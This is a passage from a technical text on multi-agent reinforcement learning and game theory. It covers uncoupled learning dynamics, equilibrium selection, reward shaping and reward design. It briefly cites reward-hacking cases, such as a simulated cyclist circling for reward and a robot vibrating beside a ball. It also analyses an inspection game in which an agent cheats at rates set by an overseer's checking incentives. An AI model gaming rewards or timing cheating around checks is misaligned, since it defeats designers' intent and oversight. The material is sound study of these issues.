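The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows at every step. With infinitely small steps, the players would circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 with η = 0.1, they spiral outwards for about 330 steps, until one of them always plays the same side.

The average policy can still approach the equilibrium, as the no-regret guarantees imply, but Garrido-Merchán warns that developers who train agents by self-play often report the final policy instead. They won't see the problem in their reward curves. In his simulation of a similar learning rule, a measure of distance from the equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202 over two thousand steps, while the return stayed at zero.

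A better learning rule can converge to the Nash equilibrium in matching pennies, but *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no uncoupled rule converges to one in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each agent's update may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current policies, but not on the others' payoffs. Most practical learning algorithms are uncoupled, because an agent rarely knows the others' payoffs.

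The proof uses a game with three players, each with two actions. Player 1 is rewarded for choosing differently from Player 2, Player 2 for choosing differently from Player 3, and Player 3 for choosing differently from Player 1. When player i succeeds, its reward is aᵢ, a number close to 1, if it used its first action, and 1 if it used its second. In equilibrium, Player 3 must be indifferent between its two actions, so Player 1 plays its first action with probability a₃/(1 + a₃). This probability depends on Player 3's rewards and not on Player 1's own. It is 0.5 if a₃ is 1 and 0.524 if a₃ is 1.1.

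Suppose an uncoupled rule reached the equilibrium in every version of this game. When a₃ is 1.1 and the other two numbers are 1, the rule must leave Player 1 at 0.524 while the others play 0.5. But Player 1's update can't depend on a₃, so Player 1 must also stay at 0.524 when a₃ is 1, where its equilibrium probability is 0.5. The same argument applies to every probability near 0.5. Player 1 therefore never corrects its own small errors while the others are at equilibrium, and neither do the other two players.

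The equilibrium attracts nearby policies only if the players' errors shrink to zero. Near the equilibrium, a table of numbers called the Jacobian describes how each player's update responds to each player's error. Stability requires the entries on the table's diagonal, which show how players respond to their own errors, to have a negative sum. Here players don't respond to their own errors, so the diagonal entries are all zero and the equilibrium can't be stable in the sense the theorem requires.

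Hart and Mas-Colell don't require the learning rule to improve anyone's payoff or be rational in any other way, but it must be smooth and deterministic, and it can use only the current policies. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), they show that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a deterministic equilibrium whenever one exists. An agent can repeat its action if nobody has changed theirs in two rounds and its own was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. This is a blind search, so it may take very long. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, with n agents and two actions each, any uncoupled method needs a number of rounds exponential in n to approximate a Nash equilibrium in the worst case.

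Another way around the theorem is to let each agent keep extra internal variables, such as a running trend in its payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) cites a proof that learning rules of this kind can reach an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium from nearby starting points in any game made up of two-player interactions. However, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) concludes that no single rule of this kind works in every game, so the designer may have to fit the rule to the game.

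Uncoupled learning does converge in two-player zero-sum games and in certain potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that an agent who knows the game belongs to one of these classes already knows something about the other agents' payoffs.

### Conventions

The simplest way to choose among equilibria is to agree on one in advance, as countries do when they decide which side of the road to drive on. Once most drivers follow the convention, each wants to follow it too, so it needs little enforcement. A designer who controls all the agents can build in a convention by giving them the same rule for breaking ties.

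Agents that train together often develop a convention that may not work with other agents. One team of robots could learn to avoid collisions in corridors by keeping left, while another learns to keep right. Neither team would have collisions on its own, but their robots could collide if the teams shared a building. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends testing cooperative agents with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

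### Safe equilibria and efficient ones

Without a convention, the learning rule may determine which equilibrium the agents reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) uses a game in which two players each choose A or B. They get 4 each if both choose A and 3 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the one who chose B gets 2.

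Both players prefer the A equilibrium, but A is the better choice only if the other player chooses it with a probability above 60%. A player who thinks both actions are equally likely expects 2 from A and 2.5 from B. Economists call the B equilibrium risk-dominant because B is the better choice under that uncertainty, and they call the A equilibrium payoff-dominant.

In log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ measures the noise. A mistake lowers the player's payoff by 2 at the A equilibrium and by 3 at the B equilibrium, so mistakes are more common at A. In the long run, the players spend exp((3 − 2)/τ) times as long at B as at A, or about 22,000 times when τ is 0.1. Garrido-Merchán finds the same result in a similar game, where the players spend almost all their time at an equilibrium with a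 payoff of 3 instead of one with a payoff of 4. He stresses that more data, larger networks or longer training won't change this, because it is a property of the learning rule.

A designer can't predict from the rewards alone which equilibrium agents will reach, because that also depends on their learning rule and their attitude to risk. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a two-stage Markov game in which each player hunts either a stag, which takes both players to catch, or a hare, which a player can catch alone. Log-linear learning led to the hare equilibrium, as the theory predicts. With the same rewards, the theory predicts the stag equilibrium for a rule that Marden and colleagues designed to favour high total payoffs. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, sufficiently risk-averse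 learners settle on one equilibrium and sufficiently risk-seeking ones on the other.

### Entropy regularisation

A designer can also change the game slightly by paying each agent for randomness. Entropy measures how unpredictable a probability distribution is. In an entropy-regularised game, each agent gets a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy at every step. Its best response is then never deterministic, and satisfies

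πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(Qᵢ(s, a)/τ)

where Qᵢ averages over the other agents' actions and includes later bonuses. An entropy-regularised equilibrium is a profile in which every agent's policy satisfies this formula. The cost is limited. In a one-shot game, no agent could raise its original payoff by more than τ times the logarithm of its number of actions by deviating.

A single agent has exactly one regularised optimum, because the entropy bonus breaks every tie. A two-player zero-sum game likewise has exactly one regularised equilibrium for any τ above zero. The bonus makes each player's best response unique at every state, so each stage game has one equilibrium and, by Shapley's contraction argument, the values are unique too. The bonus also helps with learning. In matching pennies with steps of 0.1, a τ just over 0.05 is enough to turn the outward spiral near the equilibrium into an inward one.

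A general-sum game has a unique regularised equilibrium if τ is large enough, but often has several if τ is small. In the earlier game, two drivers each earn 1 for choosing the same side of the road. If τ is at least ½, the only regularised equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin, so they choose opposite sides half the time. If τ is below ½, there are three equilibria. When τ is ¼, for example, the drivers can both toss a coin, both keep left with a probability of 0.98, or both keep right with a probability of 0.98.

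One compromise is to start with a large τ and follow the equilibrium as τ falls towards zero. In the game with payoffs of 4 and 3, the only equilibrium at τ = 1 has both players choose A with probability 0.06. At τ = 0.5 there are three equilibria, in which that probability is about 0.003, 0.67 and 0.98, but only the first connects smoothly to the equilibrium at τ = 1. The path therefore ends with both players choosing B, the safer but less profitable equilibrium. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) used this method in a game for rating language models. The game had 128 mixed equilibria, and the path led to the one that was least risky for the players if they failed to coordinate.

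Regularisation also removes the ambiguity in the turn-taking game, because the formula turns Q-values directly into probabilities, but the Q-values have to be accurate. When τ is 0.1, Player 1 sends with probability ⅔ only if its Q-value for sending exceeds its Q-value for keeping by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. If the estimated difference were too small by that amount, Player 1 would send half the time.

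## What happens to equilibrium play when a reward is changed?

If a designer changes one agent's reward in a game with a mixed equilibrium, that agent's equilibrium strategy may stay the same while another agent's changes. This can't happen in an MDP, which has only one agent. Some reward changes leave every equilibrium of a game intact, and designers use them to speed up learning.

### Potential-based shaping

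An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task gets little guidance along the way, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, but these can backfire. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward on every lap without reaching the goal. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

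Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this problem for a single agent. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping. (Φ has nothing to do with the potential Ψ of a Markov potential game.) Over a whole run from state s₀, the added rewards come to

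[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the agent started, so riding in circles adds no more than any other behaviour.

The same sum works for several agents, each with its own function Φᵢ. For every policy profile π, whether or not it is an equilibrium,

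V′ᵢ(s; π) = Vᵢ(s; π) − Φᵢ(s)

where V′ᵢ is agent i's value after shaping. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from s by the same Φᵢ(s), so a change of policy that gains an agent nothing in the original game also gains it nothing in the shaped one. The two games therefore have exactly the same Nash equilibria. The argument also covers correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko published a proof for Nash equilibria in 2011, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give another.

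A good choice for Φᵢ is agent i's equilibrium value in each state. In the earlier game that alternates between matching pennies and a second table, Player 1's values are 4.737 in state 0 and 5.263 in state 1. Shaping with these values adds 0.9 × 5.263 − 4.737 = 0 to Player 1's payoffs in state 0 and 0.9 × 4.737 − 5.263 = −1 to those in state 1. Both states are then worth 0 to Player 1, who can find its equilibrium policy by looking only at immediate payoffs. Lu and colleagues prove that this works in general, but note that a designer who doesn't know the game can only approximate these values.

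If the process stops after N steps, the sum has an extra term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which the agent can influence through its choice of final state. Suppose an agent chooses between an exit with a reward of 1 and an exit with a reward of 0, where Φ is 0 at the first exit and 2 at the second. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 1.8 for taking the second exit, so the agent takes it. Forbes and colleagues credit Marek Grześ with the fix, which is to set Φ to zero at the last step, whatever state the agent is in.

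Lu and colleagues also prove a converse. If a bonus on moves between states isn't potential-based, adding it changes the equilibrium in some game. In their construction, only one agent has a real choice: it can travel between two states directly or through a third. For some set of states, a bonus that isn't potential-based must give the two routes different totals. If the bonus is 1 higher for the detour, the original reward can be set 0.5 higher for the direct route. The agent then goes directly in the original game but takes the detour once the designer adds the bonus.

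The converse therefore matters most to a designer who knows nothing about the game. In a particular game, many changes that aren't potential-based may be harmless. For example, if agents in the prisoner's dilemma get an extra 0.5 for cooperating, both still defect, because defecting earns more than cooperating whether the other agent cooperates (5 versus 3.5) or defects (1 versus 0.5).

### Which equilibrium shaped learners reach

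Shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but it can change which of them the agents learn. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for Q-learning, shaping with a fixed Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimate of every Q(s, a). In an MDP, the initial estimates affect how quickly a learner finds an optimal policy, but not the value of that policy. In a game with several equilibria, they can also determine which one the learners reach.

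In the earlier game, two players get 4 each if both choose A and 3 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 2. In a Markov version of this game, each pair of choices leads to a different room, where the players collect these payoffs one step later and the game ends. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 1.8 and B is worth 2.25 against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, so learners tend to settle on B.

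If Φ is 5 in the room for two As and 0 everywhere else, the players get 4.5 for entering that room and 4 − 5 = −1 for leaving it. With discounting, the room is worth 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6, the same as before. But learners whose estimates all start at zero see the 4.5 before they learn about the later payoffs. Against a partner who picks A or B with equal probability, A at first seems to be worth 2.25 and B nothing. If both players are choosing A more than 60% of the time by the time their estimates include the later payoffs, A is the better choice and they stay with it. A badly chosen Φ could just as easily push them towards the worse equilibrium.

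The effect of shaping depends on the learning rule. If a learner compares complete returns from a state, shaping changes each action's return by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it doesn't favour any action.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use shaping to influence what agents learn. They train teams in a football simulator, where ordinary methods produced players that scored but kept no sensible formation. Their potential function Φ comes from a model that measures how well an image of the pitch matches an instruction, such as to attack cooperatively. A second model watches replays and changes the instruction during training. They report a higher win rate and play closer to human common sense. Devlin and Kudenko had shown in 2012 that Φ may change over time without altering the Nash equilibria,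 and Ma and colleagues prove that their shaping also leaves the equilibria unchanged. Shaping can still help agents find different policies, but the proof does not guarantee that they will learn the ones the designer wants.

### Bonuses for what other agents do

In a one-shot game, a designer can also add a bonus to an agent's reward that depends only on the other agents' actions without changing any equilibrium. The bonus is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels when the agent compares its own actions. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma gets an extra 10 whenever the other cooperates, both would be much better off if both cooperated, but both still defect.

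In a Markov game, a bonus that depends only on the other agents' actions can change an agent's best responses, because the agent's moves help decide which states it reaches, and the others may act differently in different states. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in one room and nothing in another, where a second robot pulls a lever at every step. If the first robot gets a bonus of 2 whenever the second pulls the lever, it will move to the lever room. Such a bonus doesn't change the agent's best responses if its own actions don't affect the transitions and the others use Markov policies.

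In the earlier turn-taking game, suppose Player 1 gets an extra reward of 1 whenever Player 2 keeps the turn. This makes sending the turn to Player 2 more attractive to Player 1, so Player 2 must send it back more often to keep Player 1 indifferent. Player 2's equilibrium probability of sending rises from 5/12 to 8/15. Player 1 still sends with probability ⅔, even though only its own rewards have changed.

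### The inspection game

The same effect appears in a simpler setting, the inspection game, of which the shipper and the inspector were an earlier example. An agent can cheat or comply, and an overseer decides whether to check without knowing which the agent has chosen. The agent gains g = 1 by cheating and pays a fine of f = 4 if the overseer checks. The overseer pays c = 1 for each check and loses d = 5 from cheating that it doesn't check. The agent's payoff comes first:

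| | Overseer checks | Overseer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheats | −3, −1 | 1, −5 |
| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

As in matching pennies, one side always wants to switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Let the agent cheat with probability p and the overseer check with probability q. Cheating gives the agent an expected payoff of g − qf and complying gives it 0, so the agent is indifferent when q = g/f = 0.25. Checking reduces the overseer's payoff by c and not checking reduces it by pd on average, so the overseer is indifferent when p = c/d = 0.2. At equilibrium, the agent cheats 20% of the time and the overseer checks 25% of the time. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

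| Change | Cheating | Checking | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Fine rises from 4 to 8 | 0.2 | 0.125 | −1 |
| Gain from cheating rises from 1 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Loss from cheating rises from 5 to 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1 |

Doubling the fine has no effect on cheating, because the agent's equilibrium probability of cheating depends on the overseer's payoffs, which don't include the fine. The overseer checks half as often, which saves it 0.125 per round, but it loses an extra 0.125 per round to unchecked cheating. The agent's average payoff stays at 0. Halving the cost of a check halves cheating and doesn't change the checking rate. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect.

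If the fine is below 1, the agent always cheats, because cheating gives it a higher payoff even when a check is certain. Raising the fine above the gain from cheating reduces cheating at equilibrium, but raising it further does not reduce it any more. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the conventional inspection game requires that an individual facing inspection prefers to comply.

The effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. If the overseer keeps the fine, a successful check earns the overseer f − c, and its indifference condition becomes p = c/(d + f). The probability of cheating then falls to 0.11 with a fine of 4 and 0.08 with a fine of 8, because the fine is now part of the overseer's payoffs.

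### Tsebelis's argument and its critics

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used a game of this kind between police and drivers to argue against the economic theory of crime, which treats the chance of getting caught as fixed. If the overseer in our game always checked a quarter of the time, doubling the fine to 8 would lower the expected payoff from cheating to −1, and the agent would stop. Tsebelis compares this reasoning to deciding whether to go out when it might rain. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people stay in, but the police respond to how many people speed. He calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

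He draws the same conclusion about rewards for good behaviour. If the agent gets 0.5 for complying, whether or not the overseer checks, the equilibrium rate of checking falls to 0.125 and the rate of cheating stays at 0.2. He applies the argument to regulated firms, economic sanctions and managers supervising their staff, and concludes that anyone who wants less rule-breaking should change the monitors' incentives. Heavier penalties can still help a manager who wants to monitor less often.

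As indirect evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. But that finding doesn't rule out a deterrent effect, and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) lists later field studies on both sides.

In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), two political scientists challenged Tsebelis's argument, and he replied. William Bianco objected that the police and the public meet repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game. Peter Ordeshook argued that the model needed more than two players and that Tsebelis's paper contained technical errors.

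At least one of the 1989 theorems is too strong, namely that a two-player game with no deterministic equilibrium has exactly one mixed equilibrium. For a counterexample, suppose two players each choose one of two tables and then show a coin. If they choose the same table, they play matching pennies, and if they choose different tables, they both lose 10. This game has no deterministic equilibrium, but it has a mixed one at each table. The theorem is true of the two-by-two inspection game, so the result about fines still holds there. In larger games, changing a payoff might also affect which equilibrium the players reach.

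Bianco's objection matters because repetition creates new equilibria. Suppose the same agent and overseer play our game forever, with γ = 0.9, and each learns after every round what the other did. The agent could cheat in every seventh round and the overseer never check, with both returning to the mixed equilibrium for good if either deviates. An agent that cheats early gets 1 and then nothing, while waiting is worth at least 1.02. An overseer that checks in a seventh round loses 10 in total, compared with 9.58 if it doesn't check. So neither gains by deviating, and cheating falls from one round in five to one in seven. But changing the fine still has no effect as long as it exceeds 1, because the agent's payoff at the mixed equilibrium is 0 whatever the fine.

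The penalty can affect how much crime occurs if the players never reach equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who sometimes copy a more successful peer. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle the mixed equilibrium without settling. In small ones, chance eventually eliminates all but one behaviour from each population. Crime is more likely to die out when the penalty is either large or only slightly above the gain from crime. Penalties in between carry the greatest risk that every citizen becomes a criminal.

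When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the penalty again stops mattering. Crime then dies out if it starts above the equilibrium rate and takes over if it starts below. These results depend on the assumption that people only copy one another, which means that nobody tries crime again once the last criminal has gone, however profitable it would be.

### Experiments with people

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested how people respond to changes in their own payoffs in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). In their version of matching pennies, Player 1 chose top or bottom and Player 2 chose left or right. For top-left or bottom-right, Player 1 got 80 cents and Player 2 got 40. For the other two outcomes, the payoffs were reversed. Each person played once. The experimenters then changed only Player 1's payoff for top-left.

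| Player 1's payoff for top-left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The people in Player 2's position came fairly close to equilibrium. Those in Player 1's position responded to their own payoffs, which in theory should have had no effect on their choices. But they had no chance to learn from experience, and the equilibrium might describe practised players better.

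Rauhut and Junker gave people more practice by having 196 subjects in Leipzig play 30 rounds. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. In each round, the computer put them into new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one of the potential thieves, and got 10 points for catching a theft. The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. About half the subjects had the low fine first, and the rest had the high one first.

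At equilibrium, people would steal half the time under both fines, and inspectors would check 83% of the time with the low fine and 20% with the high one. In the experiment, the higher fine reduced inspection less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. Both effects were statistically significant, and the effect on theft was stronger.

The change in theft made sense given how often inspectors checked. With the high fine, theft loses money on average if inspectors check more than 20% of the time, and they did. With the low fine, theft makes money on average if they check less than 83% of the time, which they also did. So the fine deterred theft partly because inspectors didn't fully adjust to it. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are imperfect strategists. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) analyses an experiment with the same design and number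 of subjects, and finds that people learn slowly in this situation. It probably uses the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A little randomness in people's choices can produce the same pattern, as in the entropy-regularised equilibrium described earlier, where a larger τ means more randomness. With τ = 1, doubling the fine in our inspection game from 4 to 8 lowers cheating from 0.24 to 0.11 and checking from 0.54 to 0.39. With τ = 0.1, cheating falls only from 0.182 to 0.165, and the effect disappears as τ approaches zero. A designer who trains agents with an entropy bonus should therefore expect fines to have some effect on the behaviour of the agents fined.

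*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for rule-breakers with bonuses for people who comply. Its standard analysis predicts that fines reduce rule-breaking and bonuses increase it. Both predictions would follow if the authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses itself. For example, if our overseer must pay 1 to every compliant agent it checks, checking becomes less attractive, so the probability of cheating has to rise from 0.2 to 0.33 before the overseer is indifferent between checking and not checking. In the experiment, fines did deter rule-breaking.

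### An overseer that commits to a checking rate

So far the overseer could check less when cheating fell. Suppose instead that it commits to a checking rate that the agent knows before choosing. The agent then faces a single-agent problem, in which it complies if the rate is above g/f and cheats if it is below. With a fine of 4, the overseer can stop all cheating by checking slightly more than 25% of the time. Its loss is then about 0.25 per round, compared with 1 at the equilibrium without commitment.

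The effects of changing the payoffs are now reversed. If the overseer commits to checking 20% of the time, raising the fine from 4 to 8 takes the agent from always cheating to never cheating. If the overseer can choose its rate, doubling the fine halves both the checking it needs and its costs. Halving the cost of a check halved cheating before, but it no longer affects the agent's behaviour because the agent already complies.

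Tsebelis claims that the mixed equilibrium stays the same when the police plan ahead and the public simply responds to them. He reasons that if the police checked more often than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop speeding, and the police would then want to check less. But police who had committed to their rate couldn't lower it. He also extends the claim to games in which the potential offender moves first, as when one country decides whether to violate a rule and another then decides whether to impose sanctions. This is also wrong with the payoffs used here. An overseer that saw the agent cheat would check, because it would lose 1 by checking and 5 by not checking, so the agent would expect a check and comply.

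*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) applies commitment to an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. The inspectee knows how many visits are left. Following an earlier analysis by Michael Maschler, the paper shows that if the inspector can commit to its mixed equilibrium strategy, the inspectee acts legally as long as any inspections remain. The inspector doesn't need to check more often than at the equilibrium without commitment. In our game, a rate of exactly 25% leaves the agent indifferent, but any higher rate makes compliance strictly better.

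Commitment is difficult because once the agent complies, each check lowers the overseer's reward by 1 and finds nothing, so the overseer is tempted to check less than it committed to. An overseer might let a random device it can't override decide whether to check, or hire an independent inspector under a fixed contract. A designer training two programs can freeze the overseer's policy before training the agent. If both programs keep learning, the overseer has an incentive to check less as cheating falls, and raising the fine may have no lasting effect.

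The agent also has to know the checking rate, which is usually harder to observe than the size of a fine. The overseer needs a margin for error because the agent's behaviour switches abruptly at g/f. Suppose the overseer commits to checking 26% of the time, but the agent's gain from cheating is really 1.2 instead of 1. Deterring the agent now takes a rate above 30%, so the agent always cheats and the overseer loses 3.96 per round. With a rate of 35%, the agent would not have cheated and the overseer would have lost 0.35 per round.

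## Can a designer choose rewards that produce a given equilibrium?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can choose rewards that make almost any pair of policies the only equilibrium, even if the policies are mixed. The main restriction is that both players must mix over the same number of actions. With only one agent, no reward can make a mixed policy the only optimal one. In general-sum games, ruling out other equilibria is harder, and most known methods only work for deterministic target policies.

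### Changing a zero-sum game at the lowest cost

*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) considers a designer who can change the rewards, but not the transitions, of an existing two-player zero-sum Markov game with a fixed number of steps. The designer wants a target profile to become the only Markov perfect equilibrium, and may also want the value of the game to fall in a certain range. Every reward must stay between −b and b. The designer tries to meet these requirements while changing the rewards as little as possible, measured, for example, by the total absolute change.

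A designer might want a mixed equilibrium so that drivers use all the available roads, or so that a video game is less repetitive. An attacker might want one because players may become suspicious if a game suddenly has a deterministic solution. Wu and colleagues require the equilibrium to be unique so that the players reach the target equilibrium whatever method they use to solve the game.

### Two conditions for a unique equilibrium

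Take a matrix game M with payoffs to Player 1, target mixtures p and q, and value v. Wu and colleagues prove that (p, q) is the only equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. One is a stricter version of the indifference condition. For every action a of Player 1 and every action b of Player 2,

Σ_b M(a, b) q(b) = v if p(a) > 0, and < v otherwise

Σₐ p(a) M(a, b) = v if q(b) > 0, and > v otherwise

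So each player is indifferent among the actions it uses and does strictly worse with any other.

The other condition is that a matrix built from only the actions in use must be invertible. This matrix is the part of M for those actions, with a column of −1s added on the right, a row of 1s added at the bottom, and a 0 in the bottom-right corner. It contains the coefficients of the equations that q and v must satisfy, namely that each of Player 1's actions in use earns v and that Player 2's probabilities add up to 1. If the matrix is invertible, these equations have only one solution.

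To see why this is enough, suppose Player 2 had another equilibrium mixture, q′. In a zero-sum game, p and q′ would then also form an equilibrium. So q′ could use only the actions in q, because any other action does worse against p. Each action in p would also have to earn exactly v against q′. Then q′ would satisfy the same equations as q, so it would equal q.

An invertible matrix must be square, so the two players must use the same number of actions. For example, if Player 1 mixes two actions and Player 2 always plays one, a designer can't make that the only equilibrium. Player 2 would strictly prefer its one action, so Player 1 could change its probabilities slightly without giving Player 2 a reason to switch.

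Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable game exists whenever the numbers of actions are equal and the required range includes a value strictly between −b and b. In a Markov game with H steps, the numbers must match in every state at every step, and the range must include a value strictly between −Hb and Hb. The original rewards and the transitions don't affect whether such a game exists. The designer can give every state the same value at any given time step, so that the next state doesn't affect any player's expected future payoff, and then choose the immediate rewards to produce the target mixtures. The same construction works in a discounted game without a time limit, because Shapley's theorem guarantees unique values.

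### A small example

Suppose a designer wants Player 1 in matching pennies to show heads with probability ¾, while Player 2 keeps tossing a fair coin. The cheapest change gives Player 1 these payoffs:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | ⅓ | −⅓ |
| Player 1: tails | −1 | 1 |

Player 1 shows heads more often because less is at stake when it does. A row's stake is the difference between its two payoffs, which is what Player 2 gains by choosing the right action against that row. Both stakes were originally 2. For Player 2 to be indifferent, ¾ of the stake for heads must equal ¼ of the stake for tails, so the stake for tails must be three times as large.

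If x is the new stake for heads, the total change in the payoffs is at least |x − 2| + |3x − 2|. Its minimum is 4/3, at x = 2/3. The table above achieves this minimum, and each of its rows averages 0 against a fair coin, so Player 1 is also indifferent. The determinant of the matrix in the uniqueness test is the sum of the stakes, 8/3, so the matrix is invertible. The designer could instead triple the payoffs for tails, but the total change would then be 4.

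Wu and colleagues also consider a designer who pays for the changes each time the game is played, so the cost per round is the average change in the payoffs the players actually receive. Shrinking the payoffs for heads and tripling those for tails then each cost 0.5 per round, because the larger change affects a row that Player 1 plays less often.

With a deterministic target, the cost per round can be zero. Wu and colleagues imagine two companies that bottle water from the same spring. The first has a filter that can cope with pollution from one company but not from both, and the second has no filter. The numbers show the first company's advantage in market share:

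| | Second pollutes | Second doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First pollutes | 0 | 1 |
| First doesn't | 1 | 0 |

At the only equilibrium, each company pollutes half the time. To stop both from polluting, the government needs to change only the top-right payoff, from 1 to slightly below 0. It can do this by fining the first company a little over 1 when it pollutes alone and giving the money to the second. Neither company then pollutes, so the government never has to impose the fine.

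### Relax and perturb

The indifference equations are linear in the rewards, so they are easy to handle in an optimisation problem, but the requirement that a matrix be invertible is hard to handle. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Relax and Perturb, first drops that requirement, replaces "strictly worse" with "worse by at least a small margin", and keeps the rewards slightly inside their limits. If the aim is to minimise the total absolute change in the rewards, a linear program can then find the best rewards under these constraints.

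The algorithm then adds a small random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target. The stakes in this game are inversely proportional to the target probabilities. For the target in our small example, the game's payoffs are those in the modified table above. This addition keeps the players indifferent and makes the matrix invertible with probability 1.

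Suppose, for example, that every payoff in a two-by-two game is zero and the target is for both players to toss a fair coin. Every strategy profile is then an equilibrium, including the target, so the linear program makes no change. Adding matching pennies with a stake of a fraction of a cent makes the target the only equilibrium, at almost no cost. As the margins shrink to zero, the cost of the algorithm's solution approaches the lowest possible.

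Wu and colleagues tried the algorithm on several small games. In rock-paper-scissors-fire-water, fire beats rock, paper and scissors, all three of which beat water, and water beats fire. At equilibrium, the players choose fire and water a third of the time each, and the other actions a ninth of the time each. To make all five equally likely, the algorithm raised the payoff for beating fire with water from 1 to 3, at a total cost of 4. In rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, all five actions start out equally likely. The algorithm raised the probabilities of Spock and lizard to a third each by cutting the stakes between them from 1 to ⅓, at a cost of 1.33.

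The algorithm can also change who benefits without changing how anyone plays. In a simple version of the finger game Morra, Player 1 loses 1/12 per round on average. Changing three payoffs by a total of about 0.33 makes the game fair while keeping the same equilibrium.

The method can also handle much larger tables, solving games with 512 actions per player, or 262,144 payoffs, in roughly ten seconds on a laptop. Wu and colleagues also solved Markov games with ten states, two actions per player and up to 512 steps. These were random games with known rewards and transitions, so the tests show that the computation is manageable but not that real players would respond as intended.

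Wu and colleagues suggest that when the cost of changing the rewards is a sum over states and the value need not fall in a required range, a designer can solve one stage game at a time, working backwards from the last step. This gives a valid solution, but not always the one with the lowest cost. Suppose the players play matching pennies once, and Player 2 then has to pay an extra 1 if Player 1 showed heads. At equilibrium, Player 2 shows heads only a quarter of the time. To get both players back to a fair coin, a designer working backwards would leave the extra payment alone, because the players have no choice at that step, and would then change the matching pennies payoffs at a cost of 2, although cancelling the extra payment would cost only 1.

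### Errors in the rewards

A strict deterministic equilibrium, in which each player would do worse with any other action, survives small errors in the rewards. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) uses the fact that each player still ranks its actions in the same order if every error is less than half the smallest gap between a player's payoffs. If the government in the bottled-water example sets the top-right payoff to −0.01, the target equilibrium survives errors below 0.005. Setting it to −0.5 costs about 0.5 more but raises that limit to 0.25.

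Reward errors can accumulate over time in a Markov game. If every reward may be wrong by up to ε, each agent's action values may be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), so the margin in every state must exceed 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

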